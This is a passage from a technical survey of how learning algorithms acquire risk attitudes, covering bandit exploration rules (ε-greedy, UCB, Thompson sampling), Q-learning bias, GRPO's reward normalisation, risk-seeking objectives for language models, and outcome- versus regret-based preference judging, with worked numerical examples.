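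Haupt and Narayanan's three-action simulation failed in the opposite direction. They added a third action that always yields −1, alongside the sure 0 and the payoff drawn from [−1, 1], and the learner then chose the sure 0 more often. They don't explain why, and the variance calculation doesn't predict it, because the sure 0 always looks better than the sure −1, so the extra action shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. The result is possibly because the extra action takes up a share of the exploration. When the gamble looks worse than the sure 0, the learner now tries it with probability ε/3 instead of ε/2, so its outcomes are rarer and their weights larger. Reweighting with a rate of 1/t also left the learner risk-averse under this condition.

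### Correction two: optimism about neglected actions

The other correction leaves past rewards alone and adds a bonus for having little data. *Optimistic ε-greedy* exploits by taking the action with the highest value of

μ̂_a + ρ √(log t / N_a),

where μ̂_a is the action's plain average and ρ sets the size of the bonus. An untried action counts as infinitely good. The bonus shrinks each time the learner takes the action and grows slowly while the learner neglects it. The formula comes from the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which uses it without any random exploration.

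UCB1, a common version, can recover from bad luck within a few rounds. Its bonus is √(2 log(t − 1) / N_a). Suppose the learner tries the symmetric gamble and the sure 0 once each, and the gamble loses. The gamble's average is now −1, so the learner takes the sure 0 in rounds 3 to 6. By round 7, the gamble's bonus has grown to 1.89, which gives it a score of −1 + 1.89 = 0.89. The sure 0 has been tried five times and scores 0.85, so the learner returns to the gamble.

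Haupt and Narayanan prove that Optimistic ε-greedy is risk-neutral for any number of tied actions if ρ is large enough. Their proof builds on *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021), which shows that UCB divides its rounds evenly among the best actions in the long run. Chance moves an action's average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√N_a, and the bonus exceeds that amount by a factor that grows with log t. Eventually the bonuses outweigh the effect of chance, and the learner takes whichever of the tied actions it has tried least. In simulations, the learner chose the actions about equally often with ρ = 2 but remained risk-averse with ρ = 0.02.

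This result is stronger than risk neutrality, which requires an even split only on average across runs. Under UCB, nearly every individual run approaches an even split, but extremely slowly. Kalvit and Zeevi find that the typical deviation shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / log n), where n is the number of rounds. This quantity is 0.49 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.38 after a billion. Kalvit and Zeevi think this slowness led earlier researchers to conjecture, wrongly, that the split never settles down.

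Optimism also helps when the risky action is better. Kalvit and Zeevi give a formula for the share λ of rounds that UCB devotes to the better of two actions whose means differ by a small gap Δ:

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = √(θ/ρ), with θ = Δ²n / log n.

(In their version, ρ is inside the square root of the bonus, so UCB1 has ρ = 2.) For a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, λ is about 0.75. The formula holds for large n, so this value is approximate, but it compares well with ε-greedy, which was still choosing the worse action more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

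Optimism does not make a learner risk-neutral if its objective is not. The algorithm that Sani and colleagues designed to penalise variance is similarly optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, but it would still settle on the sure 0 over the symmetric gamble.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, another widely used algorithm, keeps a probability distribution over each action's mean payoff. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its past payoffs were low.

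Kalvit and Zeevi compared UCB and Thompson sampling on pairs of actions with identical payoffs, using 20,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The share of rounds that UCB gave each action clustered around one half, while the share under Thompson sampling ranged from almost none to almost all. They call this *incomplete learning* because the algorithm fails to detect that the actions are equally good.

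They proved that if both actions always pay 0, each action's share tends to one half, and that if both always pay 1, the share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the learner has taken the first action eight times and the second once, and every payoff was 1, the probability of taking the first action again is 9/11, because the longer record of successes makes a high draw more likely. If every payoff was 0, the probability is 2/11. An early imbalance therefore reinforces itself when both actions always succeed and corrects itself when both always fail.

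The actions in this theorem are identical, so the result shows instability, not a risk attitude. Kalvit and Zeevi also simulated a choice between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, which is the symmetric gamble on a different scale. The shares under Thompson sampling again varied widely from run to run. The theorem does not settle whether the algorithm favours the sure option on average. Bayesian updating does not rule this out, as the four-round learner in the previous section shows.

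More recent work focuses on how predictable the algorithm's choices are. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that when the algorithm uses normal distributions, the number of times it takes each inferior action is nearly predetermined in the long run. It also finds that the mathematics changes substantially when several actions are equally good, which is the situation in which one would test for a risk attitude. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) widens the distributions so that researchers can draw valid statistical conclusions from the data the algorithm collects.

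A neural network can also learn its own exploration strategy. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents, each with a different intended risk attitude, on many two-option problems, each with one certain and one risky payoff. The agent intended to be risk-neutral appeared slightly risk-averse. Only one agent had that setting, so the result may be peculiar to its training run.

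### When one loss can be ruinous

Optimism works by trying uncertain actions again, which is sensible only if the learner can recover from a bad result. In the symmetric gamble, the learner loses at most 1 per try. Liaw and Plaut (2026) argue for caution in *Learning When Not to Learn*, using examples such as a self-driving car, which can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Plain ε-greedy is no safer in this respect. Its emergent risk aversion makes it take the risky action less often, but it keeps taking that action at random forever, however large the possible loss.

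In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees a new situation in each round and either abstains, which always pays 0, or commits, which means following an existing policy. Committing pays at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Each situation is a list of numbers, and its unfamiliarity is its distance from a reference point where the policy is known to work. Liaw and Plaut assume that the payoff from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

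Liaw and Plaut's first theorem concerns learners that always commit in the first round, much as UCB begins by trying every action once. Suppose committing at distance d gives a reward of 1 − Ld. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, the expected loss in the first round is infinite, and later success can't make up for it. They note that the problem remains if the learner waits a fixed number of rounds before committing, or if it commits with a constant probability at first.

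Their second theorem shows that caution can also forfeit reward. Take L = 1, let the learner face 1,000 rounds, and place every situation at distance 1,000. The reward for committing might be 1 each time, or it might be −999. The learner can find out only by committing, and one bad commitment loses almost as much as 1,000 good ones would gain. If it never commits, it may miss a total reward of 1,000. No algorithm can guarantee a loss that is small relative to the number of rounds in both cases.

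For situations between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm that treats familiar and unfamiliar situations differently. It draws a boundary around the reference point at distance log T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. For a million rounds, the boundary lies at a distance of about 14. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and commits in each cell until even an optimistic estimate of the payoff is negative:

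μ̂ + γ + L√n w < 0.

Here μ̂ is the average payoff in the cell, γ allows for the small number of observations, n is the number of dimensions, and L√n w is the most that the payoff can vary across a cell of width w. Inside the boundary, as with UCB, a run of bad luck isn't enough to make the learner avoid a cell. Outside it, the learner may miss good opportunities forever, as in the hot stove effect, but here the designer has accepted this in return for safety.

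Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's average loss per round, compared with the best possible choices, tends to zero when situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions increases. The part of the total loss that comes from learning inside the boundary grows roughly as T^(2/3) with one dimension and as T^(11/12) with ten, which is almost as fast as T. The algorithm also has to know L in advance, and if a designer sets it too low, the learner may commit where one mistake causes a far larger loss than expected. The model also includes no permanently ruinous errors. The boundary moves outwards as T grows because the learner can make up for any finite loss over enough rounds, but it could not make up for a fatal crash.

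## How update rules and reward normalisation change the attitude

In the algorithms discussed so far, learners became cautious because bad luck reduced the number of outcomes they saw. A learner that sees every outcome of a gamble can still undervalue or overvalue it, depending on how it turns those outcomes into updates.

### Learning more from losses than from gains

When a learner moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards each new outcome, that fraction is the *learning rate*, and the gap between the outcome and the estimate is the *prediction error*, or surprise. Suppose a learner uses the rate α⁺ when an outcome is better than its estimate V, and α⁻ when it is worse. For the symmetric gamble, V settles where good and bad surprises cancel on average:

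½ α⁺(1 − V) = ½ α⁻(1 + V), so V = (α⁺ − α⁻) / (α⁺ + α⁻).

With learning rates of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones, the gamble's estimated value V settles at −0.5. There, a win is a surprise of +1.5 and raises the estimate by 0.15, while a loss is a surprise of −0.5 and lowers it by 0.15. The sure option always gives 0, so its estimate stays at 0 and the learner prefers it. The learner would also choose a certain loss of 0.4 over the gamble.

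The same calculation works for the skewed gamble and for its mirror image, with its rare loss of 9.

| Gamble (true mean 0) | α⁺ = 0.1, α⁻ = 0.3 | Equal rates | α⁺ = 0.3, α⁻ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Skewed (rare large win) | −0.64 | 0 | +1.50 |
| Mirror image (rare large loss) | −1.50 | 0 | +0.64 |

Complete feedback doesn't correct this estimate, because the calculation already assumes that the learner sees the gamble's outcomes whether or not they are good. More outcomes only bring the estimate to −0.5 sooner. Partial feedback adds the hot stove effect.

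In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) deliberately weighted surprises unequally, multiplying good ones by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. The learned value of the symmetric gamble then settles at exactly −κ, so a designer can tell the risk attitude from κ. Niv and colleagues (2012) used a rule of this kind to explain people's choices between sure and risky rewards.

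Unequal rates can also help a system learn about risk without distorting its choices. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, a system learns the whole range of possible payoffs, not just the average. One version keeps many estimates of the same action's value, each with a different ratio of α⁺ to α⁻. For the symmetric gamble, some estimates settle near −1, some settle near +1, and the one with equal rates settles at 0. Together they describe the gamble, and the designer decides which of them guide the system's choices.

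### Taking the highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning, a standard method for problems with several steps, has the opposite bias. It values an action at the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, which it takes to be the highest of its current estimates.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the learner's estimates of them have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher estimate is 1/√π on average, or about 0.56. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is about 1.54 on average. This overestimate is called *maximisation bias*, and it grows in proportion to the size of the errors.

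The learner therefore favours choices that lead to noisy payoffs. Suppose one door leads to two sure payoffs of 0, and another leads to two symmetric gambles that also average 0. The higher of two single draws, one from each gamble, averages +0.5, as in the earlier example of selecting the better gamble, so the learner overvalues the second door and opens it.

More data shrinks the bias. If each estimate in the normal example averages 100 draws, the bias falls from 0.56 to 0.056. But with a fixed learning rate, the estimates stay noisy however long the learner trains. At a rate of 0.1, a bias of about 0.13 remains, even with complete feedback.

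Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) proposed keeping two estimates of each action's value, based on separate outcomes. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and uses the other set to estimate that action's value. Luck that raised an action's estimate in the first set doesn't affect its estimate in the second, so in the example with two worthless actions, the average estimate for the chosen action falls from 0.56 to 0.

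When the actions differ in true value, the double estimator is too low instead. If their true values are 1 and 0 and the errors are again standard normal, the learner picks the worse action 24% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.76 and the ordinary maximum averages 1.20, while the true maximum is 1. Noisier payoffs cause more wrong picks and lower the double estimate further, so the correction can turn a mild preference for noise into a mild aversion.

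### Policy gradients are neutral on average but can commit early

*Policy-gradient* methods, which include the usual ways of training language models by reinforcement learning, adjust the policy directly by comparing each reward with a baseline b. They don't need to compare stored payoff estimates to choose an action.

Let π be the probability of gambling and η the step size. In the simplest version, the log-odds of gambling change by η(1 − π)(r − b) after a gamble and by −ηπ(r − b) after the sure option. The average change is

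ηπ(1 − π) × (mean payoff of the gamble − sure payoff).

The spread of the payoffs doesn't appear in this expression, and the baseline cancels. The average change is therefore zero for each gamble with mean 0, and in that sense the update is risk-neutral.

However, the baseline does affect the particular series of updates a policy goes through. Suppose two actions always give a reward of 1, the policy chooses them equally often, and η is 1. The average update is zero whether the baseline is 0 or 2. With a baseline of 0, taking either action raises its probability from 50% to 62%, so the policy becomes more likely to take it again. With a baseline of 2, taking either action lowers its probability to 38%, and the policy tends to return to an even split.

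Chung and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beyond Variance Reduction* that the choice of baseline can determine whether a policy settles on the best action. They study the *natural policy gradient*, a variant of policy gradient that takes larger steps when the policy is already nearly certain. In one problem with three actions, the baseline that minimises the noise in the updates gives the policy a positive probability of settling on an inferior action. A different baseline makes the updates noisier, but the policy always settles on the best action.

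Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, study how quickly a policy commits to an action it keeps drawing. If the chance of trying anything else falls as 1/t, the policy is certain to try another action eventually. If it falls as 1/t², starting from 1/4, half of all runs never try another action. Methods that learn fast when they know the exact average update can therefore lock onto a poor action when learning from samples.

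Early commitment can fix either choice, so it is not itself a preference for safety or risk. But the simplest version of the update seems to lean towards the symmetric gamble. With a baseline of 0, the sure 0 causes no update, and each gamble moves the log-odds up or down by η(1 − π), where π is the probability of gambling. In units of η², the variance of the change per round is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for a learner that gambles 90% of the time and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, nine times as much, for one that gambles 10% of the time.

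Learners that favour the gamble therefore change their policy more slowly and tend to stay where they are. The log-odds still average zero across learners, but in the long run those that avoid the gamble end up about twice as far from zero as those that favour it. There should therefore be about half as many of them, which suggests that two-thirds of learners end up favouring the gamble, although they approach that share very slowly. This is a calculation for small step sizes, not a published result. With complete feedback, a learner that based each update on the outcomes of both options would move equally fast whichever option it favoured, and the split would be even.

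### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes the normalised advantage. When rewards involve chance, this division can change the model's risk attitude.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, the normalised advantage is +1 for the answer with the higher reward and −1 for the other, regardless of the size of the difference. Their analysis allows for random rewards, so the calculations below apply it to the skewed gamble. These calculations are not results from their paper.

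Let one sampled answer take the sure 0 and the other take the skewed gamble.

- If the gamble wins, the rewards are 9 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 4.5, so the gamble's advantage is (9 − 4.5) / 4.5 = +1.
- If it loses, the rewards are −1 and 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so its advantage is (−1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

The gamble's average normalised advantage is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8, so training pushes the policy away from it. Without the division, the advantages would be +4.5 and −0.5, which average 0. The normalised average is +0.8 for the mirror image and 0 for the symmetric gamble. The resulting attitude depends on how often an option comes out ahead, not on the margin. Raising the prize from 9 to 900 would raise the gamble's average value to 89.1 but leave its average normalised advantage at −0.8.

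The effect weakens in larger groups if the outcomes of the risky answers are independent. The table assumes that exactly half of the answers in each group take the skewed gamble.

| Group size | Average normalised advantage of a risky answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.80 |
| 4 | −0.71 |
| 8 | −0.56 |
| 16 | −0.36 |
| 32 | −0.17 |
| 64 | −0.05 |

A large win raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which reduces the win's own score. In about two-thirds of groups of eight, all four risky answers lose. The standard deviation is then only 0.5, and each risky answer scores −1. If one of them wins, the standard deviation rises to 3.15. The winner then scores +2.62 and the three losers −0.56 each, so the four average only +0.24.

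In every very large group, about a tenth of the risky answers win, so the standard deviation varies little between groups. Dividing by a constant changes the size of the step but not its direction. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in this limit, the objective becomes the expected reward divided by the standard deviation under the previous policy. *SocialRL* (2026), which applies GRPO to multi-turn conversations, derives a bias that shrinks as the group grows, assuming that the sampled conversations are independent.

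That assumption fails when all the answers depend on the same event. Suppose half the answers in a group recommend buying the same share, so they all gain or lose together. If the share behaves like the skewed gamble, each recommendation to buy scores +1 or −1 as before, and the average score is −0.8 at every group size.

Other ways of compressing rewards have similar effects. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system to play Atari games and clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. Under that rule, the skewed gamble's prize of 9 counts as 1, so a learner would correctly estimate its average clipped reward as −0.8, and more data would not change that estimate.

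### Overconfident forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested normalisation on outcomes that depend on chance. Their models predicted the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. Under this rule, honest forecasts receive the highest reward on average.

In a simulation, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of positive answers. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. Trained with GRPO, it ended up choosing 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The average gap between the chosen probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

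Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. On genes not seen in training, the gap was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 with GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. Two other common methods that don't use this division had gaps of 0.038 and 0.040. All four methods got almost the same share of yes-or-no predictions right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

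Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the two sampled forecasts are 0.80 and 0.99. The second gets a slightly higher reward if the event happens and a far lower one if it doesn't. Its average reward is −1.39, against −0.64 for the first. But it gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its normalised advantage averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes the worse forecast more probable. Moving from 0.80 to 0.99 is a gamble with a frequent small gain and a rare large loss, the same kind that normalisation favoured in the calculation above.

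Every forecast in a group is scored on the same event, so a larger group doesn't solve the problem. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO still overestimated the advantages of overconfident forecasts with groups of 1,000. As the forecasts move above 0.5, their rewards differ more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so GRPO divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger number, which leads to more overconfidence.

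The experiment measures confidence calibration, so it supports the arithmetic for gambles only indirectly. It isolates the cause well, though, because removing one term from the update fixed the forecasts in both the simulation and the language model.

### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of rewards for problems where an answer is either right or wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Their analysis assumes exact average updates, so the divisor is the same for every answer to the prompt. Dividing by it enlarges the step about five times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5 and leaves its direction unchanged. Ge and colleagues argue that larger steps are appropriate where rewards vary little, because the objective curves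 less there. In their experiments on mathematics problems, normalisation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no distinguishable difference at 7 billion.

This defence is compatible with the findings on forecasts, because the divisor is fixed for each prompt in Ge and colleagues' setting but depends on what happened in Bereket and Leskovec's. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) discusses both results and adds a case where the defence doesn't hold even without random outcomes. When every answer in a group fails, a tiny additional reward can be the only source of variation, and normalisation magnifies it to full size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same problem with noisy scores from a reward model. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 receive advantages of −1 and +1, even if the difference is only noise.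 Removing the division improved results when scores were dense and noisy, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the advantages as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the probability of a correct answer. At p = 0.1, a success scores +3 and a failure −0.33, while at p = 0.9, a success scores +0.33 and a failure −3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias, and proposes a version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

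*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a question, rather than the average of p itself. This works like a utility function over success rates. Raising one question from 90% to 100% adds 0.64 to that question's value, while raising another from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20, although both changes produce the same number of extra correct answers.

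Without the division, the advantage is each answer's reward minus the average reward of the others, multiplied by a constant, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. The average update is then risk-neutral again, provided each answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in the group.

With or without the division, every advantage is zero if all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If a policy gambles in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of eight will include a gamble. In the other groups, every answer earns the sure 0, so those groups do not change the policy, however good the gamble is.

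In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of groups of four answers gave no signal in one training run on school mathematics. They replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Accuracy after training was 73.8%, against 28.4% with normalised group advantages. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. When every answer in a group is wrong, the fixed reference pushes the policy away from all of them and so towards answers it hasn't tried, much as the high baseline did in the two-action example.

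### Risk-seeking objectives that keep exploration alive

Some developers want a model to take more risks in training. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a language model's output to a few kinds of solution. This raises *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it can lower *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats pass@k as a training objective.

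An objective that counts only the best of several attempts rewards actions whose outcomes vary widely. The best of two draws from the symmetric gamble averages +0.5, and the best of ten draws from the skewed gamble averages +5.5. The +0.5 is a real gain if someone can check all the attempts and use the best one, whereas in Q-learning it was an error because the learner could not keep the higher draw.

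Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an objective that moves smoothly between the average and the maximum reward:

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)].

When β is near 0, this objective is close to the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation for small β as the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so the objective is risk-seeking when β is positive and risk-averse when β is negative. At β = 1, the symmetric gamble is worth the same as a certain reward of 0.43, and the skewed gamble the same as a certain 6.70. At β = −1, they are worth −0.43 and −0.89.

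To apply this in training, Jiang and colleagues change only the advantage, which becomes

(1/β) × (exp(βr) / group average of exp(βr) − 1).

The method does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose only one answer in a group of 16 is correct. At β = 2, its advantage is 2.14, compared with 0.94 if the method only subtracted the mean. If 15 are correct, the one wrong answer gets −0.43 instead of −0.94. The model therefore learns more from rare successes and less from rare failures than it would with mean subtraction alone, whereas GRPO's normalisation amplifies both.

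A risk-seeking objective can also keep a policy from settling on a mediocre action. Suppose a policy chooses an action worth 1 with probability 1%, one worth 0.6 with probability 80% and one worth 0 with probability 19%. On average, the ordinary update raises the middle action's probability so much that the best action becomes less probable. At β = 8, the best action becomes more probable instead. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always has this effect, but that increasing β further eventually slows progress. In their simulation with 100 actions, policies that started near an action worth 0.6 stayed there when β was below 4 and found the action worth 1 when it was 4 or more. Rewards in this simulation were fixed, so the ordinary policy failed because of its starting point, not because of unlucky outcomes.

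Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics problems. Their method raised pass@32 by about 4 percentage points on average compared with GRPO. Pass@1 stayed about level overall and rose by about 2 points for three of the models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, pass@1 rose from 26.6% to 28.6% and pass@32 from 45.3% to 48.3% in one setting. But about 3% of problems that the GRPO model always solved became slightly unreliable, while 1% moved the other way. For some models, the risk-seeking version also did worse than the untrained model when both had hundreds of attempts.

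These results don't show that the trained models would choose a gamble over a sure payoff. A given answer to a mathematics problem is either always right or always wrong, so the only randomness is in which answer the model samples. With random rewards, the same objective would favour the gamble, as the values for β = 1 show. Favouring gambles suits a system whose attempts a program can check, but it could be harmful in one that acts once on a user's behalf.

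Several other methods pursue the same aim. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes RiskPO, which weights different parts of the reward distribution separately so that the model doesn't become certain too early. Another approach adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, but GRPO can cancel it. In a group of two, answers that differ both receive the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the average update contains none of this bonus in groups of two, a third of it in groups of four and less than half in groups of any size.

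The test used survey questions, where the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two samples per question, GRPO concentrated on the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

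## Preference comparisons that judge outcomes instead of choices

Training on preference comparisons usually provides no information about the size of a reward, whereas normalising advantages discards that information after the system has received it.

### What a comparison reveals

If responses a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a judge prefers a at

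exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. Fitting a reward model means inferring the scores from the judges' choices. If response a wins a share p of its comparisons with response b, and there are no other responses to compare, the best-fitting lead of a over b is ln(p / (1 − p)).

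Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats preference feedback as a weaker form of outcome feedback because it gives information only about the difference between two courses of action. A single comparison doesn't reveal the size of that difference. The win rate over many comparisons can reveal it, but only if judges contradict themselves more often when two responses are close. A response that every judge prefers wins 100% of the time, whether they find it slightly or vastly better.

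Comparisons also provide no direct evidence about responses that no judge saw. The reward model still scores them by extrapolating from responses it treats as similar.

### The skewed gamble, judged by its results

Suppose one response recommends the skewed gamble and another recommends the sure 0. A strict judge sees how both recommendations turned out and always prefers the one with the better result. The gamble wins the 10% of comparisons in which it returns +9 and loses the 90% in which it returns −1. The response recommending the gamble therefore gets a learned score of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, relative to the safe response, although both options are worth 0 on average.

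A less strict judge might prefer the gamble with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gamble's payoff minus the safe payoff. This logistic judge nearly always prefers a win of 9 to the sure 0, but it also prefers a loss of 1 to the sure 0 27% of the time. The gamble then wins 0.1 × 0.9999 + 0.9 × 0.269 = 34% of comparisons, and the gap is −0.65.

| Gamble, against a sure 0 | Wins with strict judges | Score gap | Wins with logistic judges | Score gap |
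|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Skewed (rare large win) | 10% | −2.2 | 34% | −0.65 |
| Mirror image (rare large loss) | 90% | +2.2 | 66% | +0.65 |

As with normalised advantages, raising the prize from 9 to 900 would barely change either of the skewed gamble's score gaps. Less sensitive judges produce less bias. If the logistic judge responded to only a tenth of the payoff difference, the gamble would win 49.9% of comparisons, and its score gap, converted back into units of payoff, would be about −0.06.

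More comparisons don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same win rate. Feedback on the unchosen action doesn't help either, because the judge already sees the results of both recommendations.

Training can then turn a moderate gap into a near-certain choice. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average score minus β times a measure of how far the trained model drifts from the original. With two possible responses, the best policy under this objective multiplies the original odds by exp(gap/β). Suppose the original model recommends each option half the time. With strict judges, the trained model recommends the gamble 10% of the time at β = 1 and about three times in ten billion at β = 0.1. With logistic judges and β = 0.1, it recommends the gamble about once in 700 answers.

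### Scoring results, or judging before the result

The bias disappears if the reward model scores each outcome and training averages the scores. Comparisons made by logistic judges imply that a win is worth 9 more than the sure 0 and a loss is worth 1 less. Reinforcement learning then averages these scores and gets 0, the correct value. The earlier calculation was wrong because it pooled wins and losses into one win rate before converting that rate into a score.

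In practice, this remedy depends on judges occasionally preferring the worse outcome, which is rare. A logistic judge prefers the sure 0 to a win of 9 only about once in 8,100 comparisons, so a thousand such comparisons will probably contain no exception. In that case, the data would be the same if the prize were 900. If judges always prefer the better outcome, any scores that put the win above 0 and the loss below it fit equally well. A reward model that assigned them +1 and −1 would value the gamble at −0.8.

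Developers could instead ask judges for amounts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collects them by asking people how much they would pay, partly because annotators often don't know how to turn the quality of a response into a number. If judges value a win at +9 and a loss at −1, the average is again 0.

The other remedy is to have judges assess the recommendation before anyone knows its result. A risk-neutral judge who knows the odds has no preference between the two options, so the gamble wins half of its comparisons and the gap is 0. However, the judge's risk attitude now affects the scores, as it does when developers train a model on choices between described gambles. A judge with the square-root utility function from the first section would consider the skewed gamble as bad as a certain loss of 0.9. The trained model then has attitude calibration only if the designer wanted it to share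 the judge's caution.

### Judging by return and judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, formalised the distinction between outcomes and decisions. In their setting, the people giving preferences compare *segments*, short stretches of a system's behaviour. The common *partial-return* model assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment. It can therefore predict a preference for a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

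Knox and colleagues proposed a model based on *regret*, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. For an action a in situation s, regret is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the expected total reward from making the best decisions from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total from taking a first and making the best decisions afterwards. Both are averages over chance, so regret doesn't depend on how a gamble turned out.

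One proof by Knox and colleagues uses a choice much like the symmetric gamble. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either r or −10 with equal probability. To maximize its average reward, a learner should take the risk if r is 11 and refuse it if r is 9. But judges who go strictly by outcomes rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons don't reveal which action is better. Judges who go by regret prefer the risky action at r = 11, even when it lost, and the safe action at r = 9, even when the risky one won. Knox and colleagues relate this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only their order, while choices between lotteries also reveal how much more one outcome is worth than another.

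Regret-based preferences provably identify the best policies, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments. This result assumes that judges can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is less likely the less they know about the task.

In the experiment with people, 50 participants gave 1,812 preferences between segments of a van's path across a grid, with +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial-return model, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. The van's moves had no random element, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat luck. The regret model did better because it also takes account of where a segment starts and ends. People may dislike a segment in which the van heads towards a sheep, even if it hasn't hit one yet.

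Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that the wording of the question moves people's preferences towards a chosen preference model, including in a task with random transitions. A developer who wants people to judge decisions may therefore get closer to that by changing the question.

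As a compromise, *SP3O* (2026) adds the estimated value of the final situation to the reward collected within the segment. This lowers the score of a segment that ends with a van about to crash, but luck within the segment still affects the score. People judging an unfinished course of action also have to guess what comes next, so their preferences mix their goals with their beliefs, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) discusses.

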